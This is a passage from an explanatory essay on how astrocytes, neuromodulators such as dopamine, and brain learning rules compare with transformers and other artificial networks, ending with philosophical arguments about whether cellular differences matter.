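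Insects have a similar system that uses octopamine and tyramine instead of noradrenaline. In fruit fly larvae, a startling touch releases these chemicals, which raise calcium in astrocytes and change the larva's behaviour. Guttenplan and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that this kind of signal also controls whether fly astrocytes respond to other transmitters, and found similar gating in mammalian astrocytes.

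The most direct evidence that astrocytes contribute to memory comes from mice. Williamson and colleagues, in *Learning-associated astrocyte ensembles regulate memory recall* (2024), labelled the hippocampal astrocytes that became active when mice learned something. Reactivating those astrocytes later was enough to trigger recall. *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity* (2025), a review, takes this as direct evidence that astrocytes may help to encode memories. But the astrocytes could trigger recall by exciting nearby neurons involved in the memory, even if the memory itself is stored in the synapses.

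### The dispute over astrocyte signals

Other experiments have found no effect of astrocyte calcium on synapses. *Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes* (2014) describes studies in which researchers either gave mouse astrocytes a foreign receptor, so that calcium could be raised on demand, or deleted a gene so that calcium rose less. Neither change noticeably affected excitatory transmission in hippocampal slices, the same kind of tissue Lefton and colleagues later used.

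The method of stimulation may explain the conflict. According to the same review, releasing calcium directly inside astrocytes made them release glutamate, whereas activating several of their receptors did not. If the method does matter, knowing that calcium rose is not enough to tell what an astrocyte is doing. Lefton and colleagues avoided part of the problem by removing a natural receptor instead of adding a foreign one. But that receptor also raises calcium, so their experiment doesn't explain why the earlier studies found nothing.

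The source of the adenosine is also in dispute. Chen and colleagues note that the behavioural importance of ATP from astrocytes remains controversial in many settings, and they cite a 2012 study which concluded that neurons release the adenosine. Their ATP sensor doesn't show which cell released the molecule, so they needed the further experiments with the calcium pump and the blocked neurons.

### A transformer built from neurons and astrocytes

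If astrocytes do compute, what might they compute in a mammal's cortex or hippocampus? Kozachkov and colleagues proposed in 2023 that they help to carry out attention, the central operation of a transformer. For each word, a transformer calculates three lists of numbers: a key k, a query q and a value v. The weight that the current word gives to word i depends on how well its own query matches that word's key:

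αᵢ = e^(kᵢ·q) / Σⱼ e^(kⱼ·q)

The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Dividing the weights by their total makes them add up to 1. This division is awkward for a brain, because every synapse involved would need access to a total taken over all the words.

In the model, synapses between active neurons strengthen as words come in, which stores each key with its value. The more active a sending neuron has been, the more sensitive its astrocyte process becomes to it. When a query arrives, the neurons produce the sum of the values, each multiplied by its e^(k·q). The astrocyte averages calcium over its processes, which gives the total of the e^(k·q) terms apart from a constant, and scales its synapses down accordingly.

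Suppose two words have values of 10 and 20, and the exponentials are 3 and 1. The neurons produce 3 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 50, and the astrocyte's total is 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing 50 by 4 gives 12.5, the same output as attention with weights of 75% and 25%.

Kozachkov and colleagues show mathematically that such a circuit can approximate the attention of any transformer, and that the approximation improves with more neurons. They also copied the weights of ALBERT, a small language model, into the circuit. With enough neurons, the simulated astrocyte's response closely followed the totals that ALBERT calculated.

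The claim that the brain contains this circuit is a conjecture. The astrocyte processes would have to adjust their sensitivity with every word, which in speech means two or three times a second. Nobody has observed such adjustments in less than a second, though Kozachkov and colleagues suggest that calcium imaging may be too slow to detect them.

It isn't clear that a brain needs astrocytes for attention either. The same paper describes a version in which an inhibitory neuron does the division, although neuroscientists disagree about whether real inhibition can divide in this way. *Short-term Hebbian learning can implement transformer-like attention* (Ellwood, 2024) describes another design that uses only neurons, whose synapses briefly strengthen when a key matches a query. *The neuroscience of transformers* (2026) fairly describes the astrocyte model as showing what tripartite synapses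 can do "in principle".

### Memories stored inside an astrocyte

*Neuron–astrocyte associative memory* (Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, 2025) presents a second model and makes a bolder claim about where memories are. It studies networks that recover a whole pattern from part of it, as people recognize a song from a few notes. The classic design is the Hopfield network, which has an "energy", a number that falls as the network runs. Each memory is a low point of the energy, where the network comes to rest. The energy depends on products of two neurons' firing rates, because each synapse joins two neurons.

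In the new model, every synapse has its own astrocyte process, and calcium or another signalling molecule passes between the processes. This links pairs of neurons to other pairs, so the energy now contains products of four firing rates:

−¼ Σ Tᵢⱼₖₗ φᵢφⱼφₖφₗ

Here φᵢ is the firing rate of neuron i, and Tᵢⱼₖₗ is the strength of the link between the process at synapse i–j and the one at synapse k–l. The memories are stored in T, inside the astrocyte.

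A network of this type with N neurons can store on the order of N³ memories. It has on the order of N² parts, counting neurons, synapses and astrocyte processes, so the number of memories per part grows in proportion to N. In an earlier design that used only neurons, the number of memories per part stayed constant as the network grew.

This advantage depends on what counts as a part. Kozachkov and colleagues estimate that storing K patterns of N bits takes about KN adjustable parameters, one per bit. Storing N³ patterns therefore takes about N⁴ parameters, so every process must have a separately adjustable link to every other process. For 1,000 neurons, that is a trillion links inside one cell. The modeled astrocyte holds more memories because it has more parameters, each of which stores no more than a parameter in a Hopfield network. If each process had only a fixed number of links, the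 capacity would drop to around N patterns, the same order as a Hopfield network's.

No one knows whether a real astrocyte has anything like a trillion adjustable links. If calcium mostly passes between neighbouring processes, it seems doubtful. The proof that the energy always falls also requires symmetries that may not hold in biology. The appendix to the preprint, *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (2023), lists them. For example, the synapse from neuron i to neuron j must be as strong as the one from j to i. A simulated network without the symmetries still learned to restore pictures with roughly 40% of the pixels hidden, so they aren't necessary for recall, but the simulation didn't test the N³ capacity.

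Kozachkov and colleagues propose an experiment to stop calcium from spreading inside astrocytes, which their model predicts would make recall much worse. But recall might also get worse if the spread of calcium only helped astrocytes to support neurons. A more telling experiment would compare circuits that hold different numbers of memories. According to their calculations, a circuit with few memories needs no links between astrocyte processes, so blocking the links should do more damage the more memories the circuit holds.

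### A missing mechanism or a familiar one?

If they are right, both models make brains look more like AI. In one, astrocytes do what transformers already do. In the other, they implement a kind of memory network that AI researchers described in 2016, and when every link in that model has the same strength, it approximates transformer attention. The zebrafish's tally of failed attempts is easier still to reproduce. An artificial unit that feeds 0.9 of its output back to itself at every step keeps the same count, and a transformer can attend to each failed attempt directly if the attempts are in its input.

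On current evidence, astrocytes don't give brains an operation that artificial networks lack, but this covers only the operations researchers have described. In the animal experiments, astrocytes changed how circuits responded for seconds or minutes at a time, whereas a trained network's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Extra slow-changing units could imitate this, but one astrocyte might need a separate unit for each of up to 2 million synapses. Nobody knows what learning rule, if any, sets an astrocyte's sensitivity.

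Astrocytes also affect how to interpret the evidence for convergence. Recordings of spikes miss the calcium in astrocytes, just as they miss the processing in dendrites. Brain scans may pick up astrocyte activity as well as neural activity, since astrocytes help to regulate the blood flow that the scans measure. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems compare networks with fixed weights, but a patch of hippocampus flooded with noradrenaline has different effective weights from the same patch a minute earlier, so it isn't obvious which state an artificial network should match.

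## How neuromodulators direct circuits and learning

An ordinary transmitter crosses a synapse and acts on the next neuron within a few thousandths of a second. A neuromodulator can drift to cells that have no synapse with the cell that released it, and its effects can last for seconds, minutes or hours. Examples include dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline (which acts partly through astrocytes) and the neuropeptides, a large family of small protein-like molecules. Neuromodulators change what a circuit does with its existing connections and influence which connections experience strengthens.

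### One circuit, several rhythms

Eve Marder found that wiring alone does not fix a circuit's output. *Women in Neuroscience* recounts that neuroscientists commonly assumed it did when she began her career. She made the finding in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that moves a crab's stomach. The ganglion produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm filters food, repeats about once a second and normally runs all the time. The gastric mill rhythm chews food, takes about ten seconds per cycle and starts only when sensory or modulatory signals trigger it.

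Biologists have identified every neuron in both circuits and mapped the connections, so they can tell when a change in output has a cause other than the wiring. Gnanabharathi, Fahoum and Blitz (2024), in *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, bathed the crab ganglion in a single neuropeptide. They also silenced one neuron, because the cell that naturally releases the peptide also inhibits that neuron. LPG cells, which usually fire only with the fast rhythm, then fired with both rhythms, alternating short bursts with long ones. The fast rhythm sped up during LPG's long bursts and slowed during another part of the chewing cycle. Both effects disappeared when the researchers killed the LPG cells.

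Taking neuromodulators away also changes the circuit. Hamood, Haddad and colleagues found in *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal* (2015) that the pyloric rhythm slowed within 30 minutes of losing its modulatory input, and that its neurons fired at different points in the cycle. When Gnanabharathi and colleagues cut the nerves that carry this input, seven of 19 ganglia had no usable pyloric rhythm. Marder's review *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012) concludes that the wiring provides only "a minimal structure", from which neuromodulators construct the working circuit.

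*Beyond the connectome* (2012) describes similar reconfiguration in worms, flies and the vertebrate retina. According to the Simons Foundation (2022), neurons in the worm *C. elegans* influence each other differently from what the wiring map predicts, partly because some signals bypass the synapses. The map's predictions were more accurate in the worm's pharynx, which has less of this "wireless" signalling. No one has a comparable map of the human cortex, so it is uncertain how much of the cortex's behaviour neuromodulators determine.

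A simple way to add a neuromodulator to the artificial unit is to multiply the weighted sum by a gain, g:

h = σ(g × Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

Suppose a neuron excites itself through a connection with a weight of 0.8 and has no other input and no bias. If its activity starts at 1, every step multiplies it by 0.8g:

| Gain | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
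| 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weight is 0.8 at every gain. At the lowest gain, the circuit's response fades almost immediately, while at the highest its activity persists indefinitely, so the circuit acts as a simple short-term memory.

Real neuromodulators do more than this. *Dopamine*, a 2014 review, lists effects on several of the pyloric neurons' electrical currents, on the strength of their synapses and on where spikes begin. LPG's long bursts come from the cell's own currents, and a unit without such currents could not produce a rhythm by itself, whatever the value of g.

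### Dopamine as a reward prediction error

The best-known theory of how a neuromodulator directs learning is that dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. The mathematics comes from AI. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal difference learning, in which a system estimates the value V(s) of each situation s, meaning the total reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. When the system moves from s to the next situation s′ and receives a reward r, the prediction error is

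δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The system then adds a fraction of δ to V(s), so its next prediction is a little better.

Suppose a mouse hears a tone at unpredictable moments and gets juice worth 1 shortly afterwards. γ is 0.9, and the mouse corrects its estimate by half of each error. For simplicity, the value of waiting for a tone stays at 0.

| | V(tone) at the start | δ at the tone | δ when juice is due |
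|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second trial | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Third trial | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Juice withheld | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |

The prediction error moves from the juice to the tone, and becomes negative if the juice doesn't come. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported this pattern in the dopamine neurons of macaques. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) calls it probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but notes that only 55% to 80% of the neurons in the original experiments showed it. The pattern can also be hard to detect in single cells. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024) reports that 13 of 44 neurons in rats responded significantly to an unexpected reward and 7 to a missing one, although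 the average shifted in the predicted direction both times.

Experiments that manipulate dopamine neurons also provide causal evidence. A rat that already knows that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that is later added to the tone. The formula explains this, because δ is 0 when the food arrives and there is no error to learn from. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues stimulated the dopamine neurons of such rats, which then learned about the light. Other researchers found that briefly inhibiting dopamine neurons had the effect of a negative error.

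### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, every dopamine neuron should carry the same δ. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, tested a different idea, distributional reinforcement learning, which AI researchers had recently introduced to improve game-playing programs. A system that learns this way keeps many predictions at once, some optimistic and some pessimistic, that together describe the whole range of possible rewards.

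The predictions differ because the predictors differ in how heavily they weight positive errors, where the reward is better than predicted, relative to negative ones. If a reward is either 0 or 10 with equal probability, a predictor that weights positive errors three times as heavily as negative ones settles at the prediction V where 3 × (10 − V) = V, which is 7.5. With the weights reversed it settles at 2.5, and with equal weights at the average, 5. A reward of 5 would then produce a negative error in the optimistic predictor and a positive error in the pessimistic one.

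Dabney and colleagues found something similar in recordings from mice that received randomly chosen amounts of liquid between 0.1 and 20 microlitres. When the reward was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 fired significantly below it. Neurons that amplified positive errors also tended to need a larger reward before they responded positively, as the theory predicts. Most of the mice had too few recorded cells to analyse separately, but the mouse with the most cells showed the same pattern. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports comparable diversity in primate cortex.

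In *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) take the result as a sign that AI research is on the right track. It is a good example of engineering and evolution producing the same method, but some dopamine neurons don't seem to track reward at all.

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to choose a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or low. They recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions. Dopamine rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to reward. The response shrank as the mice learned the task, and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise.

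This fits an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it expected to take it. If a mouse expects with 90% probability to go left after a low sound and does so, the error is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. At 50%, the error would be 0.5. The calculation doesn't include reward, so learning from this signal leads the animal to repeat whatever it usually does in that situation. When Greenstreet and colleagues stimulated dopamine in this region as the mice made a choice, the mice gradually began to favour that choice. The stimulation didn't affect the choice in progress, and the mice neither sought out nor avoided places where they received it.

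Animals seem to learn the right action from reward, and repetition then turns it into a habit. In the researchers' computer model, a learner with only action prediction errors, which reinforce repetition, couldn't discover the right action and kept choosing at random. Adding these errors to ordinary reward learning sped up learning. The results in mice were consistent with this. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, and began to matter consistently only once the mice were right more than 65% of the time.

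Other laboratories have concluded that dopamine in the same region signals threat. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw responses to threats there, in the same mice. They suggest that two populations of dopamine neurons may be mixed in the region, but nobody has settled this yet.

In the standard account, the brain uses a cue to predict a reward. Vijay Namboodiri's group offers a more radical challenge, proposing that the brain learns in the opposite direction, by looking back from each reward to identify the cues that came before it. If a tone preceded 90% of rewards, and tones are three times as common as rewards, then by Bayes' rule the probability that a tone will be followed by a reward is 0.9 × 1/3, or 30%.

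The group's strongest evidence is in Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. Mice that received a tone and sugar water about once a minute took 94 trials to learn that the two were connected. Mice that received them about every ten minutes took 8.8 trials, so both sets of mice learned in roughly the same total time. Giving mice only six closely spaced trials a day didn't speed up their learning, which rules out fewer daily rewards as the reason the widely spaced trials worked better.

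The backward-looking model predicts this because it updates its record of past cues only when a reward comes, so each reward has to count for more when rewards are rarer. The standard model doesn't predict it, but it fit the data much more closely when Burke and colleagues set its learning rate by hand to follow the same rule. The evidence still favoured their own model by about 15 to 1. Their rule was less accurate for mice with an hour between rewards, which took 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

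Qian and colleagues' results favour forward prediction. Unannounced extra rewards weakened a cue's association with reward more than extra rewards that followed a second cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) objects that the mice may have treated the two cues as similar, in which case the rewards that followed the second cue would have protected what the mice had learned about the first.

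Dopamine also responds to prediction errors that have nothing to do with reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) let rats learn that one neutral cue followed another. There was no reward or anything else of value to predict, so δ should have been 0 throughout, but dopamine release still tracked errors in predicting the cues. The evidence that dopamine carries prediction errors is very strong, but the claim that these errors are only about reward looks wrong. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the standard theory substantially or to abandon it.

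### Backpropagation and the brain's learning rules

A prediction error is useful only if it changes the right connections. Artificial networks determine how to change each connection with backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the loss. It starts with the error at the output and works backwards to calculate an error for each unit. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error of the receiving unit times the activity of the sending unit.

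If a unit feeds two output units through weights of 0.5 and −2, and their errors are 0.2 and 0.1, the unit's own error is 0.5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.1 = −0.1, assuming that σ has a slope of 1 at each point. The negative sign means that more activity from this unit would have lowered the loss. To calculate the same number, a brain would have to send the errors back through connections with weights of 0.5 and −2. Axons normally carry signals in one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections and would have to keep them matched to the first as learning changed both.

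Many neuroscientists instead describe learning with three-factor rules:

Δw = η × e × M

The first two factors are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons. Together they leave a mark on the synapse, the eligibility trace e, which fades with time. The third factor, M, is a neuromodulator such as dopamine, and η is the learning rate. If a trace starts at 1 and halves every second, it has fallen to 0.25 when a dopamine signal of 0.9 arrives two seconds later. A learning rate of 0.1 then changes the synapse's strength by 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.0225.

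Learning from a shared dopamine signal needs no backward pass, but it is much less precise than backpropagation. Suppose a mouse turns left and finds juice while happening to twitch its ear. The dopamine strengthens the synapses that drove the turn and also those that drove the twitch. Over many trials, the twitch will coincide with juice no more often than chance, so its effect should average out. This averaging takes longer when more synapses share one signal, whereas backpropagation computes each connection's contribution separately on every example.

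Greenstreet and colleagues' stimulation experiments fit such a rule. Extra dopamine in the tail of the striatum changed later choices when it came during the choice, but had no significant effect when it came with the outcome. They also treat it as established that reward prediction errors drive changes at the synapses from cortex to striatum. It is much less certain how far such rules explain learning within the cortex.

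Some teaching signals in the brain are more specific than a single broadcast. In the cerebellum, which helps adjust movements, climbing fibres deliver error signals to individual neurons. The review *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* (2019) argues that these signals vary in size with the error. It also describes a proposed learning rule that contradicts the accepted one, so neuroscientists haven't settled how these signals change synapses.

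The hippocampus has a learning rule, behavioural timescale plasticity, that looks quite unlike gradual error correction. In this rule, which *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* (2023) reviews, a single long calcium event in a neuron's distant dendrites strengthens synapses that were active within seconds before or after it. The pairing doesn't have to be repeated, so when a mouse explores a new room, one of its neurons can start responding to a particular spot after one such event. Backpropagation usually makes small changes over many examples, because a large change to suit one example tends to damage what the network has learned from others.

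The effect of learning on a synapse also depends on where the synapse is on the neuron. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, taught mice to fear a sound and then recorded from neurons in the auditory cortex. Responses to the sound had grown in the tuft, the far end of the apical dendrite, but not in the basal dendrites. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* (2026) found that fear learning rearranged inhibitory synapses on the basal dendrites of hippocampal neurons and made those at the start of the axon more stable.

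These results don't prove that different parts of a neuron follow different learning rules, because the tuft and the basal dendrites receive different inputs, and one rule could therefore produce both outcomes. *Synaptic Plasticity Depends on the Fine-Scale Input Pattern in Thin Dendrites* (2020) supports that idea more strongly, with evidence that a local response in a dendrite helps to determine whether its synapses change. The classical view gave that role to "backpropagating" spikes (unrelated to the backpropagation algorithm), which travel back from the cell body and reach the whole neuron.

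There are at least three proposals for how a brain might get the benefits of backpropagation without carrying it out exactly. Feedback alignment drops the requirement that backward connections match forward ones. In simulations, errors sent back through fixed random weights can still train a network, because the forward weights gradually adjust until the random feedback is useful. This works much less well on difficult tasks, such as recognizing objects in large collections of photographs. In a second proposal, feedback from higher areas would reach a neuron's apical dendrite, and the difference between that feedback and the predicted feedback would serve as the neuron's own error signal. In the third, predictive coding, each level of the brain would predict the activity of the level below and adjust when the prediction is wrong. Under certain conditions, the resulting weight changes come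 close to those of backpropagation.

All three are hypotheses. They show that the biological obstacles could be overcome, and the dendritic version fits the anatomy well. But when Raugel and colleagues looked for backpropagation's error signals in human brain activity, the order and location didn't match what backpropagation would predict. The brain may use another approximation, different rules in different regions, or something no one has thought of.

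### Where the reward comes from

The formula for δ takes the reward r as given. In an Atari game, the programmers supply it. In an animal, something has to determine that sugar is good and an electric shock is bad before the animal has learned about either.

The hypothalamus and the brainstem do much of that work. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors hormones, body temperature and blood salt concentration. The brainstem receives signals from the tongue and gut. Both connect, directly or through other regions, with the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. An essay in Asterisk that builds on a theory by Steven Byrnes calls these mostly hardwired regions a "steering subsystem" and contrasts them with a "learning subsystem" that includes the cortex, hippocampus and striatum.

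The steering regions also process sensory input themselves. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, detects motion, threats and face-like patterns before the cortex finishes processing the scene. This could allow an infant to find faces interesting before it has learned what a face is.

Experiments on mice have identified some of the circuits. *Asterisk* describes work by Catherine Dulac's laboratory on hypothalamic neurons that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mice meet again. David Anderson's group found another hypothalamic circuit that combines internal state with social contact to control mating. A mouse therefore values company more when it is lonely than when it has just had plenty of contact.

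Food works the same way. Dudhabhate and Costa cite an experiment in which making one particular reward less valuable to an animal immediately reduced the dopamine response to it. One way to express this is to define reward as the reduction of a need:

r = need before − need after

If a mouse's need for salt is 8 and a salty drink lowers it to 5, the drink has a reward value of 3. If the mouse needs no salt, the same drink has a value of zero, or a negative value if it leaves the animal with too much salt. The formula is a hypothesis and can't cover everything, since animals also play and explore when they lack nothing obvious. But it is well established that reward depends on the state of the body.

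Learning can also affect what dopamine neurons respond to. A young songbird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. According to *Asterisk*, some of its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memorized version. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. The wish to copy may be innate, but the bird judges its singing against a song it learned from a particular tutor.

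The claim that hundreds or thousands of separate innate signals train different parts of the cortex is more speculative. *Asterisk* offers two pieces of indirect support. First, a 2023 survey found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one might expect if evolution had built many specific instructions there. But these regions also regulate breathing, temperature and hormones, which might require many specialized cells whether or not the regions train the cortex. Second, fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of the fly's centre for learning associations. This is good evidence that a brain can have many teaching signals, though not that the human cortex does.

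### The nearest equivalents in AI

Artificial networks can already reconfigure themselves without changing their weights. In learned gating, a network calculates a gain g from the context and multiplies a unit's activity by it, as in the gain equation. Attention similarly scales the flow of information between tokens. Many large language models are also mixtures of experts, in which a small router selects which parts of the network process each token. Like the crab's ganglion, such a model contains several circuits and uses only some of them at a time.

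Brains and language models differ in what controls their gates. A language model calculates its gates from its input text, using weights trained on the same loss as the rest of the network. The crab's peptide comes from outside the ganglion, and hunger can influence a mouse for hours regardless of what the mouse is looking at. Researchers can imitate an outside influence by adding a fixed pattern to a model's activity at every token, a technique called steering, but a person chooses the setting, whereas in an animal the body does. Steering also doesn't change the weights, while dopamine can affect both how a circuit responds now and what it learns.

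The dopamine signal has a much closer counterpart in reinforcement learning, the advantage estimate, which measures how much better an action turned out than the system expected. Its simplest form is r + γV(s′) − V(s), the same formula as δ. A common method for language models drops V and instead compares each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same question. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so training makes the first and last more likely and the other two less likely.

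Backpropagation then turns the advantage into a separate adjustment for every weight, but no one has found a mechanism in the brain that does this with dopamine. A language model's weights also normally stay fixed after deployment, whereas a mouse's dopamine neurons continue to drive its learning.

Pretraining even has an equivalent of action prediction errors. The error for the token that actually comes next is 1 minus the probability the model gave it, the same calculation as for the mouse that went left. The model is learning to repeat other people's words, though, not its own actions. Training a model on its own earlier answers is a closer match, but unless something selects the good answers first, the model only becomes more likely to do what it already did. Greenstreet and colleagues found the same weakness in their simulated learner.

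The nearest equivalent to the innate circuits that supply r is a reward model, the network that predicts human ratings during post-training. It can respond to context and judge things a hypothalamus can't, such as whether an explanation of tax law is clear. But it has no needs that rise and fall, so an answer to a given question gets the same score however many times the model being trained has given it, while a mouse's tenth drink of salty water is worth less to it than the first. A mouse also keeps its hypothalamus for life, whereas developers usually leave the reward model out of the finished product.

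## Whether cellular differences change what a system thinks and wants

Brains have dendrites, astrocytes and neuromodulators, and artificial networks don't. There are two positions on whether these differences give people and AIs different thoughts and aims. The first is that very different parts can carry out the same function, so the cellular differences matter little. The second, which the neuroscientist Romain Brette and the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta defend, is that treating the brain as a computer leaves out much of what matters in a living brain.

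### The case that cells are a detail

The first position rests on what philosophers call multiple realizability, the idea that different physical systems can do the same thing. For example, a brain, a calculator and an abacus can all add. Some philosophers go further and say that computation is medium independent, meaning that it requires almost nothing specific of the material. Morse code is medium independent in this sense because it needs only a difference between short and long, so it can be sent with a lamp or a whistle, or written in a notebook. A mousetrap is not, because although it can work in many ways, it has to be able to hold a mouse.

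The best evidence for this position is that AI works. The Transmitter's essay *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that transformers succeeded despite being very unlike brains. They lack the feedback connections found throughout the cortex, and attention multiplies one pattern of activity by another, which would be awkward for neurons. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini also argues that the success of networks that model the visual system shows that neural computation is medium independent.

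Piccinini's argument faces Guest and Martin's objection that a network can predict brain activity while working differently from the brain. The success of transformers is stronger evidence, but it shows only that a system can be intelligent without brain cells, not that it will think or want what people do. A calculator and an abacus agree because people designed both to add, but nobody designed a brain and a language model to compute the same function.

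### The case that the computer picture leaves out too much

Brette (2026), in *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*, argues that brains are not programmable. McCulloch and Pitts proved that a network of on-off neurons can carry out any logical function, but only if somebody chooses the right weights. A pile of transistors could also compute anything if somebody wired it up, but that doesn't make the pile a computer. Brains have no such programmer. Evolution has no goal, and the genome contains no list of synaptic strengths. Learning does change synapses, but only through the brain's own processes, so a cat can't program itself to play chess. In his summary of the book, *The brain, in theory*, Brette proposes seeing the brain as a self-organized, developing community of living entities.

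One reply is that trained networks aren't programmed in this sense either, since gradient descent sets their weights. Wang (2026) makes a similar point in a Chinese review of the book, *大脑是不是一台计算机* ("Is the Brain a Computer?"), and complains that Brette offers no workable alternative. To study a living brain, researchers have to take it apart, and what they then describe looks like a machine again. Wang also reports Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap's view that the dispute is about the meaning of "computer". The brain is a computer if the word covers any physical device that could in principle compute everything computable, but not if it means a human-made machine that works through its inputs step by step.

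Brette's more useful point for alignment is that synaptic strengths keep changing as a brain works, unlike the weights of a finished language model.

Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, bases her argument on efficiency. She imagines using a forearm to send signals. The arm carries one bit if only two positions count, but five bits if the receiver can distinguish, say, 32 angles, since 2⁵ = 32. The second code conveys more information with the same arm, but it is harder to transfer to something that doesn't bend. Digital computers work like the first code in that they make no use of most physical properties of their parts, and they use energy, for example on cooling fans, to stop those properties from interfering.

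Chirimuuta argues that selection against such waste would have led brains to use as many properties of living cells as possible, including chemistry that the cells already needed for other purposes. The zebrafish glia fit this argument well because they signal by releasing ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. In *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* (2022), Chirimuuta applies the argument to Marr's levels. A computer's designer separates the properties that process information from those that only keep the machine running. If the brain has no such separation, we can't assume that the steps of its computation are independent of the parts that carry them out.

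Chirimuuta calls a system practically medium independent if it has a formal description that people could implement in a fundamentally different material with realistic resources, and that accounts for everything the system is known to do. She says that current network models of brain areas can be implemented this way but don't account for everything those areas are known to do. A description of every molecule might account for everything but be impractical to implement in another material. She concludes that human-like AI, which for her includes consciousness and understanding, isn't feasible on digital hardware. But she allows that artificial networks may already have "an alien form of information processing" that deserves to be called intelligence. So the success of AI doesn't refute her, and on her view it isn't evidence that AIs resemble people.

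Chirimuuta's argument better supports the conclusion that cellular details make the brain efficient than the conclusion that they change what it computes. A slide rule multiplies by using the lengths of its scales, and a calculator gets the same product with many transistors. Evolution may likewise have used every resource-saving shortcut that cells offered without changing the result. Her second condition is also very strict, since an alignment argument may need an AI to share only one human capacity, such as the concept of harm. She acknowledges that neuroscientists haven't settled how much detail a model can omit, and cites a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of cortex did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one.

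### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

People who think cells are a detail can also appeal to a theorem. Antikythera's *Ourselves*, a chapter of an online book about intelligence, uses it to answer the objection that real neurons are vastly more complex than artificial ones. The theorem concerns networks with a single layer of N units between input and output. With one input x, such a network computes

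g(x) = c₁σ(a₁x + b₁) + … + c_Nσ(a_Nx + b_N)

The universal approximation theorem applies to any continuous function f on a limited range of inputs. For any margin of error, however small, it guarantees that some N and some choice of weights keep g(x) within that margin of f(x) over the whole range. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the version that George Cybenko proved in 1989, for an S-shaped σ. Later versions cover other choices of σ, provided it isn't a polynomial.

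For example, let f(x) be x² for inputs between 0 and 1, and let σ replace negative totals with zero. Two units are enough for a rough match:

g(x) = 0.5σ(x) + σ(x − 0.5)

A two-unit network can approximate x² between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.0625, and ten units can reduce the largest error to 0.0025. The universal approximation theorem guarantees nothing outside that range. At x = 10, the two-unit network gives 14.5 instead of 100.

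The theorem also doesn't specify how many units a given accuracy requires or how to find the weights. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that good weights can exist without gradient descent ever reaching them. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) makes the stronger claim that proving a network exists doesn't imply that an algorithm can compute it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a paper sceptical of AI, accepts that networks have enough capacity but denies that the theorem shows they can learn the right function. That reading of the theorem is correct. Training has found good weights for many hard tasks, but this is an empirical result and doesn't follow from the theorem.

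Beniaguev and colleagues' imitation of a simulated neuron is better evidence than the theorem because they trained a network of a definite size to do it. But they could generate as many correct examples as they wanted from the simulation, and nobody has that many examples of a person's judgments about unusual cases. Many functions fit a limited set of examples, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that training would find the human one.

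### Three ways a cellular feature can matter

Some cellular features may only save a brain energy or space, or let it react sooner, without enabling it to do anything that an ordinary network couldn't learn to do from the same examples.

A feature can also change what a system learns from the same experience. Suppose two learners see several red balls labelled "dax" and several blue cubes labelled "not dax". One concludes that "dax" means round and the other that it means red. Both conclusions fit every example, but the learners would disagree about whether a red cube is a dax. Researchers call a built-in tendency to prefer one such conclusion an inductive bias.

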